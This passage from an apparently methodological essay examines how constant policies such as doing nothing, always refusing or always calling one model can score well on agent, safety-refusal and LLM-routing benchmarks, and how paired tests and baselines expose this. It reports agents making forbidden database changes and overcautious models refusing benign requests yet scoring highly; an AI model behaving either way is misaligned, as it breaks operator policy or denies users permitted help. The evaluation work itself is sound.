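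The version of the banking tasks maintained by UK Government BEIS has a different sort of baseline, in which an evaluator can run the agent without access to the bank's documents. This measures what an agent can achieve by guessing at the rules, much as running a model without images does for visual benchmarks. Sierra also tested agents with exactly the documents they needed. At the benchmark's release, this raised the success rate from about 25% for the best model to about 40%.

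Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a separate benchmark of 507 business tasks. In its main example, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room, and the agent passes only if it adds the request to the booking and closes the support ticket with the correct resolution. A refusal test could work the same way by requiring the agent to close the ticket as "denied", so that an agent that did nothing would fail.

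Requiring an explicit refusal rules out an agent that does nothing, but an agent that refuses every request would still pass. To catch that agent, the benchmark also needs similar requests that the policy allows.

### Graders can be constant too

An obvious fix is to have a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent behaved properly. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such judges on 2,160 conversations from the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. The agents were two versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025.

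Im also used a much simpler check, which compares whether a task calls for a change to the database with whether the agent made one:

| | Agent changed the database | Agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a change | correct action | missed action |
| Task calls for no change | premature commitment | correct refusal |

A silent agent still gets credit for "correct refusal" under this scheme, but it would score 100% in the bottom row and 0% in the top row, which reveals that it never acts. The check is limited because "correct action" means only that the agent changed something, even if it made the wrong change.

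Without added safeguards, the agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. These rates understate the problem, because the totals include tasks that called for a change, where forbidden changes couldn't be counted. If 38% of the airline tasks call for no change, as in the original benchmark, the agents made a forbidden change in about half of the conversations where they should have made none. The retail rate is low at least partly because few retail tasks call for a refusal.

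Two people reviewed 120 of the conversations. They confirmed 11 forbidden changes and found 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything correctly. The table shows how several judges who were given the full conversation handled these cases.

| Judge | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Correct conversations passed (of 55) | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 54 | 54% |
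| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 0 | 55 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 44 | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 15 | 64% |

On these 66 conversations, GPT-4.1-mini with the policy was indistinguishable from a rule that passes everything. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy made it much stricter but hardly any better at telling good conversations from bad ones. Eleven cases are too few for precise rates, but the pattern is clear enough to show that a judge needs checking on both good and bad conversations before anyone relies on it.

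The judges did no better at deciding whether the agent had complied with the policy. On a sample weighted to represent all the conversations, the four main evaluation methods, including the database check, agreed with the human verdicts 60% to 67% of the time. Labelling every conversation "compliant" would have matched the human verdicts 69% of the time.

### Harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes

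Safety tests that measure whether a model refuses harmful requests have the same structure as the airline tasks. A model can get a perfect score by always refusing if every request is harmful, or by always complying if every request is harmless. Each set is degenerate on its own, like a single opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, but combining them can make a discriminative test.

Combining safe and unsafe requests works best when the two sets look alike. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts that change as few words as possible, for instance by replacing the process with a person. A model cannot pass both versions by refusing whenever it sees the word "kill" or by answering everything.

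*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) presents a new method of safety training that improves results on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. A model that refused everything would also do well on AdvBench, so the paper checks several training methods on XSTest, which contains both safe and unsafe questions. After training with a fixed refusal message as the target reply, a model refused 76.0% of the unsafe questions and 9.2% of the safe ones. Its decision to refuse clearly depended on the question, even though the wording of the refusal was fixed.

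Neither rate means much alone, because a model can raise the first to 100% by always refusing and lower the second to 0% by always complying. The difference between them, 66.8 percentage points here, is zero for any policy that ignores the question.

### Ninety harmful requests and ten benign ones

The mix of requests determines how high a constant policy can score. Suppose a test has 90 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and 10 benign ones, which it should answer.

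| Policy | Harmful refused | Benign answered | Overall | Groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 50% |
| Always comply | 0 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 10% | 50% |
| Right 90% of the time on both | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Overcautious | 87 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 92% | 73% |

A model that handles both groups well gets the same overall score as one that refuses everything. The overcautious model, which refuses half of the benign requests, scores higher than both.

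The equal-weight score is the average of the two groups' success rates. It also equals

50% + ½ × (refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on benign requests)

When the two groups are weighted equally, any policy that ignores the request scores exactly 50%, even if it refuses at random, because its refusal rate is the same in both groups. The conditioning gap is then 50 points. With the overall score, the gap is only the smaller group's share of the requests, which is 10 points here.

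Reweighting can't make up for having so few benign requests. Each one is worth 5 points of the equal-weight score. For a model that is right 90% of the time on both groups, the standard error of that score is 5 points, compared with 3 if the test had 50 requests of each kind. Reporting the two rates separately, with their counts, would show this uncertainty.

### When doing nothing is right

Arguably, an agent should be able to pass these tests by doing nothing. An agent that leaves a non-refundable booking alone has produced the outcome the airline wants, so failing it would be strange.

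Refusing a forbidden request deserves credit, but it isn't evidence of good judgement until we know what the same agent does when it should act. A test can score both by pairing each forbidden request with a permitted one and counting the pair as passed only if the agent refuses the first and carries out the second. An agent that always refuses or always complies then scores zero. An agent that refuses at random with probability r passes a pair with probability r(1 − r), which is at most 25%.

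Pair scoring is stricter than averaging. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of the two cases in a pair passes between 80% and 90% of the pairs, depending on how often it gets both cases wrong. Evaluators should still report results for the two cases separately, because a failed pair doesn't show whether the agent was too cautious or not cautious enough.

Adding a safeguard can also reduce the number of legitimate requests an agent completes. Im tried one that checked each proposed change before it reached the database, asked the agent to revise rejected changes, and ended the conversation if the revisions also failed the check. It didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the retail tasks, it turned 17 of GPT-4.1's successes into failures and 4 failures into successes, though this difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. In two of the failures,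 the safeguard had rejected a valid change because it received only a shortened record of the conversation, which left out the order's status or the customer's identity check.

A stronger version of the objection is that some mistakes are so costly that always refusing really is the best policy. That is possible, since the best policy depends on the payoffs, as it did for the prostate biopsies in the first section. Take the model that errs on 10% of requests in both groups, and suppose that answering a harmful request is L times as bad as refusing a benign one. If a share h of requests is harmful, always refusing is better when

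L > 9(1 − h)/h

In the 90-and-10 test, L only has to exceed 1. If 1% of real requests are harmful, it has to exceed 891. A test with mostly harmful requests can therefore make total refusal look sensible for a service where it would be a bad policy. If L really does exceed 891, the regime is nearly or fully degenerate, and a high score in it is no evidence that the model can tell harmful requests from benign ones.

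### Surface cues in paired prompts

Paired prompts rule out constant policies, but they don't show what a model is responding to. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes the pairs in XSTest as a test of whether a system can recognise intent instead of reacting to keywords. A system that reacts only to the word the two versions share will fail, but the versions must also differ in some words, and a system can pass by reacting to those.

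A model could distinguish the two questions about killing by refusing whenever a violent verb is followed by a word for a person. That rule is conditional and handles both questions correctly, but it would also refuse a novelist who asks how to kill a person off in chapter three. As with the mouse and the corner, the rule gives the same results as the intended one on the test but not elsewhere.

The restricted class for this claim is the set of policies that use only superficial features of the prompt. An evaluator can estimate how well they do by training a simple classifier on word counts from some of the pairs and testing it on the rest. If the classifier separates the held-out pairs nearly as well as the language model does, the test is close to degenerate for the claim that the model recognises intent. A low score would be weaker evidence that the test is discriminative, because a few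 hundred sentences may be too few for the classifier to learn cues that a language model has already learned. The XSTest questions have been public since 2023, so models may also have been trained on them.

Using the same words in both versions removes these cues, but the agent then needs other information to tell the versions apart. In service tasks, this can easily come from the database. In one τ-bench example, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket booked 21 hours earlier, and the policy allows it. If the booking had been made six hours earlier, it would fall outside the 24-hour limit and the agent should refuse. The customer can use the same words both times, so an agent can reliably get both right only if it looks up the booking and applies the rule.

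## Choosing a language model for each question: learned routers against one fixed model

A *router* reads each question and chooses which of several language models should answer it. The constant policy sends every question to the same model. This is a much stronger baseline than an agent that does nothing, because that model can be the best one available. A router is worth having only if it scores higher than that model, or scores as well for less money.

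### A scale from algorithm selection

Computer scientists faced the same choice with ordinary programs. One program may solve a scheduling problem in seconds but take hours on the next, while another does the reverse. In 1976, Rice posed the *algorithm selection problem*, which is to choose the best program for each problem.

The field judges a selector against two reference points, which *ASlib* (2015), a library of test problems, defines. The *single best solver* is the program with the best overall score. The *virtual best solver* is an imaginary selector that always picks the best program for each problem, which nobody can know until all of them have run. The usual score is:

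share of the gap closed = (selector − single best solver) / (virtual best solver − single best solver)

A selector that matches the single best solver scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. A selector that does worse than the single best solver scores below 0 (*sunny-as2*, 2020). Some papers, such as *No Panacea in Planning* (2024), reverse the scale, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the single best solver.

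Selectors of this kind can work well. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) reports that in the 2017 speed tests the virtual best solver was on average 31.8 times as fast as the single best solver, and that the competitors' selectors captured a significant part of that advantage. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) reports that a selector for this problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities) closed about 73% of the gap in tour length when programs had 10 seconds to run, and 66% when they had 60.

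*Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) gives two conditions for large gains from choosing a program for each problem. The programs must have complementary strengths, and the problems must have features that take little compute to extract and predict which program will do well. Language models clearly meet the first condition, but the evidence that questions meet the second is much weaker.

### How much of the gap routers close

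The largest comparison is *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its first regime uses 20 small models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters and 15 datasets covering mathematics, code, logic, knowledge and emotion recognition. The routers trained on 70% of the questions and were tested on the other 30%. Scores are averages over five random splits.

| Policy | Average accuracy | Share of gap to outcome oracle | Share of gap to per-dataset oracle |
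|---|---|---|---|
| RouterDC | 61.33% | −28% | −131% |
| Best single model (Qwen3-8B) | 68.01% | 0% | 0% |
| GraphRouter | 70.29% | 10% | 45% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24% | 14% | 63% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88% | 16% | 76% |
| Avengers | 71.94% | 17% | 77% |
| Per-dataset oracle | 73.10% | 22% | 100% |
| Outcome oracle | 91.64% | 100% | – |

The *outcome oracle* is the same as the virtual best solver, and gets a question right whenever any of the 20 models does. The *per-dataset oracle* is much cruder, because it uses the test results to choose just one model for each of the 15 datasets.

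The best router, Avengers, gained 3.93 points over the best single model. That is 17% of the 23.63 points the outcome oracle gained, but 77% of the 5.09 points available from the lookup table. This suggests that routers are fairly good at recognising the kind of question and poor at telling apart questions of the same kind. Avengers sorts the training questions into 64 clusters by similarity and sends each new question to the model that did best in its cluster. When Li and colleagues replaced the network that measures similarity with a far smaller one, Avengers' accuracy fell by less than a point.

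Their second regime has 13 large models and 10 datasets. GPT-5 was the best single model with 65.96%, and the best router, Avengers-Pro, scored 68.58%. The per-dataset oracle scored 69.16% and the outcome oracle 85.66%, so the router closed 13% of one gap and 82% of the other. The results for each dataset show where its gain came from:

| Dataset | GPT-5 | Avengers-Pro | Best single model for that dataset |
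|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | 16.7% | 35.2% | 35.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 48.5% | 57.6% | 54.5% |
| ArenaHard (following instructions) | 69.9% | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| Average of the other seven | 74.9% | 73.9% | 74.9% |

GPT-5 was the best model on each of the other seven datasets, and the router did slightly worse than it on all seven. SWE-Bench alone supplied 71% of the router's net gain, and to get it the router only had to recognise a software task and avoid GPT-5. On SimpleQA, however, the router beat every individual model. No policy that sends the whole dataset to one model could have done that, so the router must have usefully sent different questions of the same kind to different models.

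A router can also do much worse than the constant policy. The commercial router OpenRouter averaged 49.7% on the nine datasets it could run. GPT-5, one of the models OpenRouter could call, averaged 65.6% on the same nine.

These scores leave out price, which is often the main reason for routing. Avengers-Pro could match GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Including cost in the payoff creates a different regime, in which a router can be valuable without answering more questions correctly.

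### Four levels of performance

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, explain why the outcome oracle is a poor guide to what a router could achieve. They separate four levels:

1. **Best fixed model:** the accuracy of always calling the one best model.
2. **Best tested router:** the highest accuracy among the routers someone has actually built, with the constant policies included.
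3. **Best possible router given the signal:** the highest accuracy that any rule could reach using only what the router sees before it chooses, such as the question or a task label.
4. **Outcome oracle:** the chance that at least one model is right.

Each level is at least as high as the one before it. The conditioning gap is the third level minus the first, and the usual "oracle gap" is the fourth minus the first.

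Write b for the best fixed model and Z for the signal. The gain available from the signal is zero exactly when, for every value of Z that occurs,

P(b is right | Z) = the largest P(m is right | Z) over all models m

In other words, no value of the signal ever makes another model a better bet than b.

For example, suppose half the questions are about mathematics and half about law, and the router's only input is the subject. Model A is right on 90% of the mathematics questions and 60% of the law questions, and model B on 80% and 55%. Within each subject, their mistakes are independent. Model A averages 75%. At least one model is right on 98% of the mathematics questions and 82% of the law questions, so the outcome oracle scores 90%. The oracle gap is 15 points, but routing by subject cannot improve on always using A, because A is more accurate in both subjects. If B's accuracy in law were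 65%, routing by subject would gain 2.5 points over always using A, and the oracle gap would be 17 points.

Multiple-choice questions can produce a large oracle gap by chance alone. If eight models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time, while the best fixed model would score 25%. No router could use that 65-point gap to improve the score, because nothing in a question indicates which model will guess correctly. In the experiments of Shihab and colleagues, eight real models had an outcome oracle of 91.3% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Luck doesn't fully explain that score, since the models do know some of the material, but a score near 90% is not evidence that their knowledge is complementary.

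A router's failure doesn't show that routing can't work, because the learner may be at fault, as in the memory tasks. A router's score therefore puts a lower limit on the third level but no upper limit. For a signal with only a few values, such as a task label, one can find an upper limit by estimating every model's accuracy for each value. That limit applies only to routing by the label, not to routing by the full question.

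The third level is also of limited use when the signal is the full question. If the models answer without randomness, as they did in this study, the question's wording determines which models will be right. The best possible router would then match the outcome oracle, but it would have to predict every model's answer and know the correct one. Real routers fall short in that case because the prediction is difficult, not because they lack information.

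Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, found no detectable gain from routing between several trained versions of one model. As a control, they then tested a case where the versions had predictable specialities, and a router recovered about half the oracle gap. The earlier failure is more informative because the control showed that routing could work when such specialities existed.

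### When the oracle counts lucky answers

A language model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) allows for this by defining the virtual best solver as the program with the best *expected* performance on each problem. Oracles for language models often use a single answer from each model instead, so their scores include lucky successes that no router could predict.

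*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) measures the effect by sampling 30 answers from each model to each problem. For one pair of models, choosing the more reliable model for each problem scored only 0.58 points higher than always using the better one. An oracle built from one answer per model scored from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending on which sampled answers it used. This 2.8-point range, due to chance in sampling, is several times larger than the gain the oracle was meant to measure.

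How much luck matters depends on the models. Cakiroglu and colleagues compared five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random training seed, and counted the share of problems that a copy solves with a probability of at least 10%. Choosing the best copy for each problem seemed to raise this share by 11.3 points, but sampling noise could account for 9.6 of them. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine quite different models and found that luck mattered little. Judging each model by the majority of ten answers lowered the oracle's score only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of its lead over the best router remained.

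A simple remedy is to require success twice. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) chooses between different ways of running one model. Its stricter oracle counts a question as solved only if the same option is right in two independent attempts. This test errs on the low side, because an option that is right 80% of the time passes it only 64% of the time.

### The routing plateau

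Lu and colleagues also tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On average, only 0.22 points separated the top five methods, and the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the outcome oracle. K-nearest neighbours, one of the simplest methods, picks the model that did best on the training questions most similar to the new one. It was among the leaders on every benchmark.

More training helped only slightly. One training set was enlarged from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, a bigger network was used to process the questions, and the whole router was trained instead of only its last stage. Eight routers improved by 1.24 points on average but remained 13.27 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbours matched their average without any such fine-tuning.

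Most of the remaining gap comes from questions that few models can answer. Depending on the benchmark, these made up 9% to 43% of questions but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. Even on these questions, routers mostly called the models with the best overall record, although the correct answers were spread much more evenly across the pool. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers learn which models are generally strong, and that progress may require giving routers the beginning of a model's answer as input. The first conclusion fits the evidence well. The second is plausible, but the failure of 21 methods does not prove that a router can't choose well from the question alone.

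Their main results table has no row for always calling the best single model, so it doesn't show whether, or by how much, the plateau lies above that constant policy. The routers' disagreements give a partial answer, because two constant policies would agree on every question or on none. On the CARROT/SPROUT benchmark, some pairs of leading routers chose different models for 70% of the questions, so at least one router in each such pair was conditional. Their scores were still close because each won about as many of the disputed questions as it lost. On RouterBench, some pairs disagreed on only 0.8% of questions, as they would if both had nearly collapsed to the same model. Reporting how often each router called its most-used model would show how close it was to a constant policy.

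### Choosing the best constant on the test questions

To compare a router or an oracle with the best single model, researchers must first decide which model is best. They often choose the model with the highest score on the test questions and then compute an ordinary confidence interval for the difference. That interval is invalid because they did not choose the model before seeing the scores.

Suppose eight models are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes. On a test of 300 questions, the highest score will average about 64% by chance. A router with a true accuracy of 62% is better than every one of these models, but it will usually score below the top scorer on this test. The inflated baseline also makes the measured oracle gap too small on average. This error is conservative, but the ordinary confidence interval can still miss the true gap too often.

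The problem is small when one model is clearly ahead. In the first regime of *LLMRouterBench*, Qwen3-8B led the next model by 2.75 points on more than 3,000 test questions, so it would probably have led on a fresh sample too.

The cleanest solution is to choose the baseline on questions outside the test set. *Routeability Before Routing* (2026), for instance, selects the best single model on the training questions before using the test scores. An ordinary confidence interval is then valid for comparing the router with that model.

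Shihab and colleagues also give a correction for choosing and testing on the same questions. They compute an interval for the accuracy of every fixed model, every router and the oracle, and make each one wide enough that all of them hold at once with 95% probability. Whichever model is truly best, the following limit is then safe:

lower limit of router gain = (highest lower limit among the policies) − (highest upper limit among the fixed models)

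A negative result is reported as zero, because the policies include those that always choose the same model, so the best policy can't do worse than the best fixed model.

They applied this to eight models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and eleven policies. Eight of the policies always choose the same model, one policy per model, and the other three are learned routers. The baseline is the best model for each dataset, so a router gets no credit for only recognising which dataset a question comes from. GSM8K has 200 questions here and the other datasets have 300 each. The last three columns show 95% intervals in percentage points.

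| Dataset | Best fixed model | Best router | Outcome oracle | Oracle gap, ordinary | Oracle gap, corrected | Router gain, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 6.6 to 13.6 | 1.6 to 18.1 | 0 to 12.2 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 23.0 to 33.4 | 16.2 to 39.3 | 0 to 18.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 14.7 to 26.2 | 4.1 to 35.6 | 0 to 20.9 |
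| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 25.5 to 36.2 | 18.1 to 42.6 | 0 to 17.5 |

The oracle gap is real on all four datasets, since its corrected lower limit is always above zero. The best router closed between 7.5% and 14.4% of that gap. The lower limit for the router's gain is zero on all four datasets, so these intervals don't establish that any of the three learned routers beats the best fixed model.

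They don't establish that the routers are useless either, because the upper limits allow gains of 12 to 21 points. With so few questions, the correction also requires a very large gain. On HellaSwag, a router would have had to beat the best fixed model by about 16 points for the lower limit to rise above zero. On ARC-Challenge, even a router as good as the outcome oracle would have been borderline.

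According to the paper's abstract, strong routers beat the best fixed model. The best router answered 22 more of the 1,100 questions correctly than that model did, with gains of 4, 8, 3 and 7 on the four datasets. This is encouraging, but the difference is too small to support the claim without a test that compares the router, question by question, with a fixed model chosen beforehand.

Such a paired test did detect harm from one selector, which ran all eight models and used the answer with the highest confidence. On GSM8K, it corrected 16 of the best model's mistakes but replaced 39 of that model's correct answers with wrong ones, lowering accuracy from 66.0% to 54.5%. The selector's choices plainly depended on the question, but it was less accurate than the constant policy of always using the best model.

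### A lookup table with seven rows

A router that beats the best single model may only have learned that one model is good at code and another at mathematics. To support the claim that it responds to individual questions, it should also beat a table that assigns one model to each type of task. The restricted class is then the set of all such tables. No router in *LLMRouterBench* beat the per-dataset oracle on average, although the oracle had the advantage of using the test results to pick the best model for each dataset.

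In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) measured how well such a table can perform. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 98 questions, each in Korean, English and Hindi (294 in total). The questions covered seven task types, including arithmetic, coding and extracting data from documents.

Lee ran everything twice with identical settings, including a temperature of 0, which is meant to remove randomness. Even so, 221 of the 4,116 scores (5.37%) changed between right and wrong. Lee therefore counted a model as right only if it was right both times.

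| Policy | Questions right (of 294) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 5) | 245 | 0% |
| One model per task type | 266 | 72% |
| One model per task type and language | 268 | 79% |
| Outcome oracle | 274 | 100% |

Routing could improve at most 29 questions, and the seven-row table improves 21 of them. Adding language improves two more, leaving six for a router that reads the individual question. Each task type came from a single source, so the table's gains may come from differences between datasets rather than between kinds of task, much like those of the per-dataset oracle.

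Lee compares these small differences with the 5.37% of scores that changed, but that figure overstates how unstable the totals are, because the 115 changes from right to wrong were largely cancelled out by 106 from wrong to right. No model's total changed by more than nine questions. By that standard, a difference of six questions could easily be noise, while one of 21 is larger than rerunning alone would explain.

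The choice of the best single model was much less stable. Five different models came first across ten reasonable ways of scoring the same answers, and Claude Opus 5 led by only one question under the main rule. Because the best single model sets the zero point of the scale, that point is uncertain even before any router is compared with it.

The most serious weakness is that Lee used the same 294 questions to assign a model to each task type and to score the resulting table. Requiring two correct answers reduces the luck in each score, but the table still benefits from being scored on the questions used to build it. Suppose all 14 models had an independent 83% chance of answering each question correctly. Choosing the best-scoring model for each task type would then beat the best single model by about 17 questions, even though no model had a speciality. Real models tend to fail on the same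 questions, so the benefit is probably smaller, but it could still account for many of the 21 questions.

Lee states this limitation and argues that 14 questions for each combination of task and language are too few to split. That objection is fair for the 21-row table but less fair for the seven-row one. Cross-validation could set aside one question at a time, in all three languages, choose the model for its task type using the other 13 questions, and score that model on the question left out. The best single model would need to be chosen and scored the same way. Every model has already answered every question, so this would require no new answers.

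## Designing the test and reporting it by regime

A router that always calls one model, a mouse that always runs to the corner and an agent that never acts can all score well because ignoring the situation doesn't lower their scores on most of the test. The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | Claim about the agent | Restricted class | Source of degeneracy | Repair | How to find the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
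| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | adapts to its partner | fixed sequences of moves | one known opponent at a time | mix opponents that call for different replies | calculate it |
| Donation game | treats partners according to their reputations | constant gifts and signals | giving to everyone costs little | opponents that penalise gifts to bad recipients, and more bad recipients | calculate it in simplified versions, otherwise search for the best constant |
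| StarCraft battles | responds to the battle | plans based on the time step and the unit | the same start every time and little randomness | random armies and positions | train agents with and without observations |
| Memory tasks | remembers what it saw | policies that use only the current observation | the current observation is enough | make identical observations call for different actions | calculate it for simple tasks, otherwise train agents |
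| Mazes | seeks the cheese | policies that head for the corner | the cheese is almost always in the corner | move the cheese more often | calculate it for open grids, otherwise train agents |
| Service and safety tests | knows when to act | always refusing, always complying, doing nothing | most requests call for the same response | pair forbidden requests with permitted ones | score the constant policies directly |
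| Routing | picks the right model for each question | one fixed model, or one per task type | the same model is always the best bet | models whose strengths the question reveals | bound it with an oracle |

The last column determines how much a result can prove. Let F be the value of the best policy that may use the information and R the value of the best restricted policy, so the gap is F − R. A trained agent's score shows only that F or R is at least that high, while an oracle's score is at least as high as F. Chance aside, it follows that

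gap ≤ (oracle's score) − (score of any restricted policy)

The difference between two trained agents is too large if the restricted agent trained badly and too small if the other agent did, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

Finding a good restricted policy therefore settles the question, as the blind agents of Ellis and colleagues did on four StarCraft maps. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the gap is positive. That requires an upper limit on R, which usually means calculating R, as one can for T-Maze or for a prisoner's dilemma with two possible partners.

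### A procedure in seven steps

1. **State the claim.** "The agent cooperates conditionally" is too vague to test. "The agent cooperates less after its partner defects, and earns more by doing so" names the input, the response and the benefit.

2. **Name the restricted class.** Remove the input named in the claim and leave everything else, such as the clock or the list of available actions. If a simpler explanation would also fit, include it in the class. A router that supposedly reads each question has to beat a table with one model per task type.

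3. **Find the best restricted policy, using separate data.** The cheapest candidates cost almost nothing to test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran an empty record through τ-bench's published scoring code, without calling any model, and found that it passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues had reported 6%, or about seven tasks, so even this baseline should come with the version of the code. oasys-mas' *Baselines*, the documentation for a simulated wildfire, describes a do-nothing policy and a random one for the same purpose. Neither has to be the best restricted policy, so evaluators should also try every fixed action, or train a restricted agent with as much tuning as the main one. They should pick the winner on one set of cases and score it on another. Shihab and colleagues split each dataset in half for this and opened the test half only once.

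4. **Establish an attainable ceiling.** An oracle that sees hidden information may set a limit that no agent can reach. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails*, simulate two competing hotels, one of which sets its prices by a fixed rule that depends on how many rooms it has left. A model that saw only what the other hotel could see predicted those prices with 77% accuracy. Adding the number of rooms raised this to 95%, but an agent that can't see the rooms shouldn't have to match the second figure. Oracles that pick the highest of several noisy scores also come out too high on average, a bias that *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects for in routing.

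5. **Vary one dial.** Choose a parameter that moves the gap from zero to a large value, such as the share of bad partners or of mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and hold everything else fixed. An agent's lead over the best restricted policy should grow and shrink with the gap. If it still leads a trained baseline when the gap is zero, the lead has some other cause, such as a better network.

6. **Probe the behaviour.** Change only the relevant input and see whether the output changes. Then change an irrelevant input for comparison. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) analyses 32 comparisons in which researchers had added irrelevant context to test questions. The overall score typically moved by 0.7 percentage points, but the scores on individual questions moved by about 6.8 points on average, because most of the changes cancelled out. A response to the relevant input is evidence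 only if it is larger than this kind of noise.

7. **Report each regime separately, by rules fixed in advance.** Before scoring any answers, Lee decided to build a learned router only if the oracle beat the best single model by at least 5 points. It did so by 9.86 points. But the oracle's lead over a table with one model per task type was only 2.7 points, so the same threshold with a stronger baseline would have ruled the router out. Fixing a rule early stops anyone from adjusting it to suit the results, but the rule can still use the wrong comparison.

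### A dial in use: when a coding agent should verify its work

*Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have written a program and must decide whether a full set of tests is worth running. A program that passes earns a reward. Less demanding checks, such as a few public tests or a small language model's assessment, give some evidence beforehand. The Bayesian controllers use this evidence to update the probability that the program is correct, and then choose whether to check further, write a new program, run the full tests or stop.

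There are two obvious constant policies, which are to verify every program and to stop at once. Suppose the reward is 100, verification costs C, and a program is correct with probability b. Always verifying earns 100b − C and stopping earns 0. An agent that knew for certain whether the program was correct would verify only correct ones and earn b(100 − C), provided C is below 100. For a single program, then,

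conditioning gap ≤ min(b(100 − C), (1 − b)C)

Real checks are fallible and cost something, so the true gap is smaller. On MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 gets 78.7% of programs right at the first attempt, which gives these values:

| Cost of verification | Always verify | Stop at once | Perfect knowledge | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.7 | 0 | 74.8 | 1.1 |
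| 50 | 28.7 | 0 | 39.4 | 10.7 |
| 79 | −0.3 | 0 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 90 | −11.3 | 0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 100 or more | −21.3 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Evidence about the program is most useful when the two constant policies perform equally well. It has no value if verification deducts nothing from the reward or all of it.

Papamarkou and colleagues recorded which of their policies won at 7,020 combinations of benchmark, model, cost and reward. Always verifying tended to win when verification cost less than about a tenth of the reward. When it cost between about a tenth and roughly all of the reward, the usual winner was a simple rule that runs the public tests and verifies only if the program passes them. The Bayesian controllers won when verification cost more than that.

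That last region is much weaker evidence for the controllers than it looks. When verification costs as much as the reward, even a correct program earns nothing, so stopping immediately is optimal and the regime is degenerate. Papamarkou and colleagues measure each policy's lead over a policy that always verifies, and none of their eight baselines stops immediately.

The missing baseline also matters at slightly lower costs. In the paper's main example, Claude Haiku 4.5 repairs real software, 21.4% of its first attempts are correct, and verification costs 90. Verifying the first attempt loses 68.6 on average. A controller that knew whether each first attempt was correct would earn only 2.1 more on average than one that always stopped, and writing another program can't help because it costs 10, the most that a verified program can earn. Almost all of a controller's lead over always verifying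 could therefore come from verifying less often, regardless of the evidence about each program. The middle region is better evidence that conditioning helps, because the best rule there depends on the public test results.

### What degenerate regimes are good for

A degenerate regime can show whether a training method finds a good policy when a constant one is enough, but not whether the agent behaves conditionally. A method that scores far below the reference in such a regime has some other weakness, which may also explain its failures in harder regimes. Lin and colleagues use degenerate regimes as sanity checks and state that every method they tested reaches the reference score, but several baselines fall well short of it in their own summary of scores. Publishing each method's score in these regimes lets readers check such statements.

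Testing in one degenerate regime is not enough, because an agent whose output is stuck at the maximum passes whenever the maximum is best. A sound check needs two regimes, one where the best output is always the maximum and one where it is always the minimum. The two extremes of an adjustable parameter often provide them. A separate agent needs to be trained in each regime, because a single agent that faces both has to tell them apart.

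### How an average hides the result

Suppose a paper tests two learners in nine regimes, eight of them degenerate. A constant learner scores 95% of the optimum in those eight and 50% in the discriminative one, so it averages 90%. A conditional learner scores 95% in all nine. It leads by 45 points in the one regime that tests conditional behaviour, but by only 5 on average. With 99 degenerate regimes instead of eight, its average lead would be less than half a point.

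The ranking would reverse if the conditional learner scored 89% in the eight degenerate regimes, because its average would then be 89.7%, below the constant learner's.

General checks on averages don't solve this problem. Oh (2026), in *Position*, applies three of them to models at the top of ten public leaderboards:

- Is the average lead more than 0.2 times its standard deviation across tasks?
- Does the leader win on more than 60% of tasks?
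- Would someone have to remove more than 20% of the tasks to erase the lead?

More than half of the comparisons failed at least one check. The conditional learner with 95% throughout would fail two, because it wins in only one of nine regimes and loses its lead when that regime is removed. These failures are a fair objection to the claim that it is the better learner in general, but that one regime contains all the evidence that it behaves conditionally.

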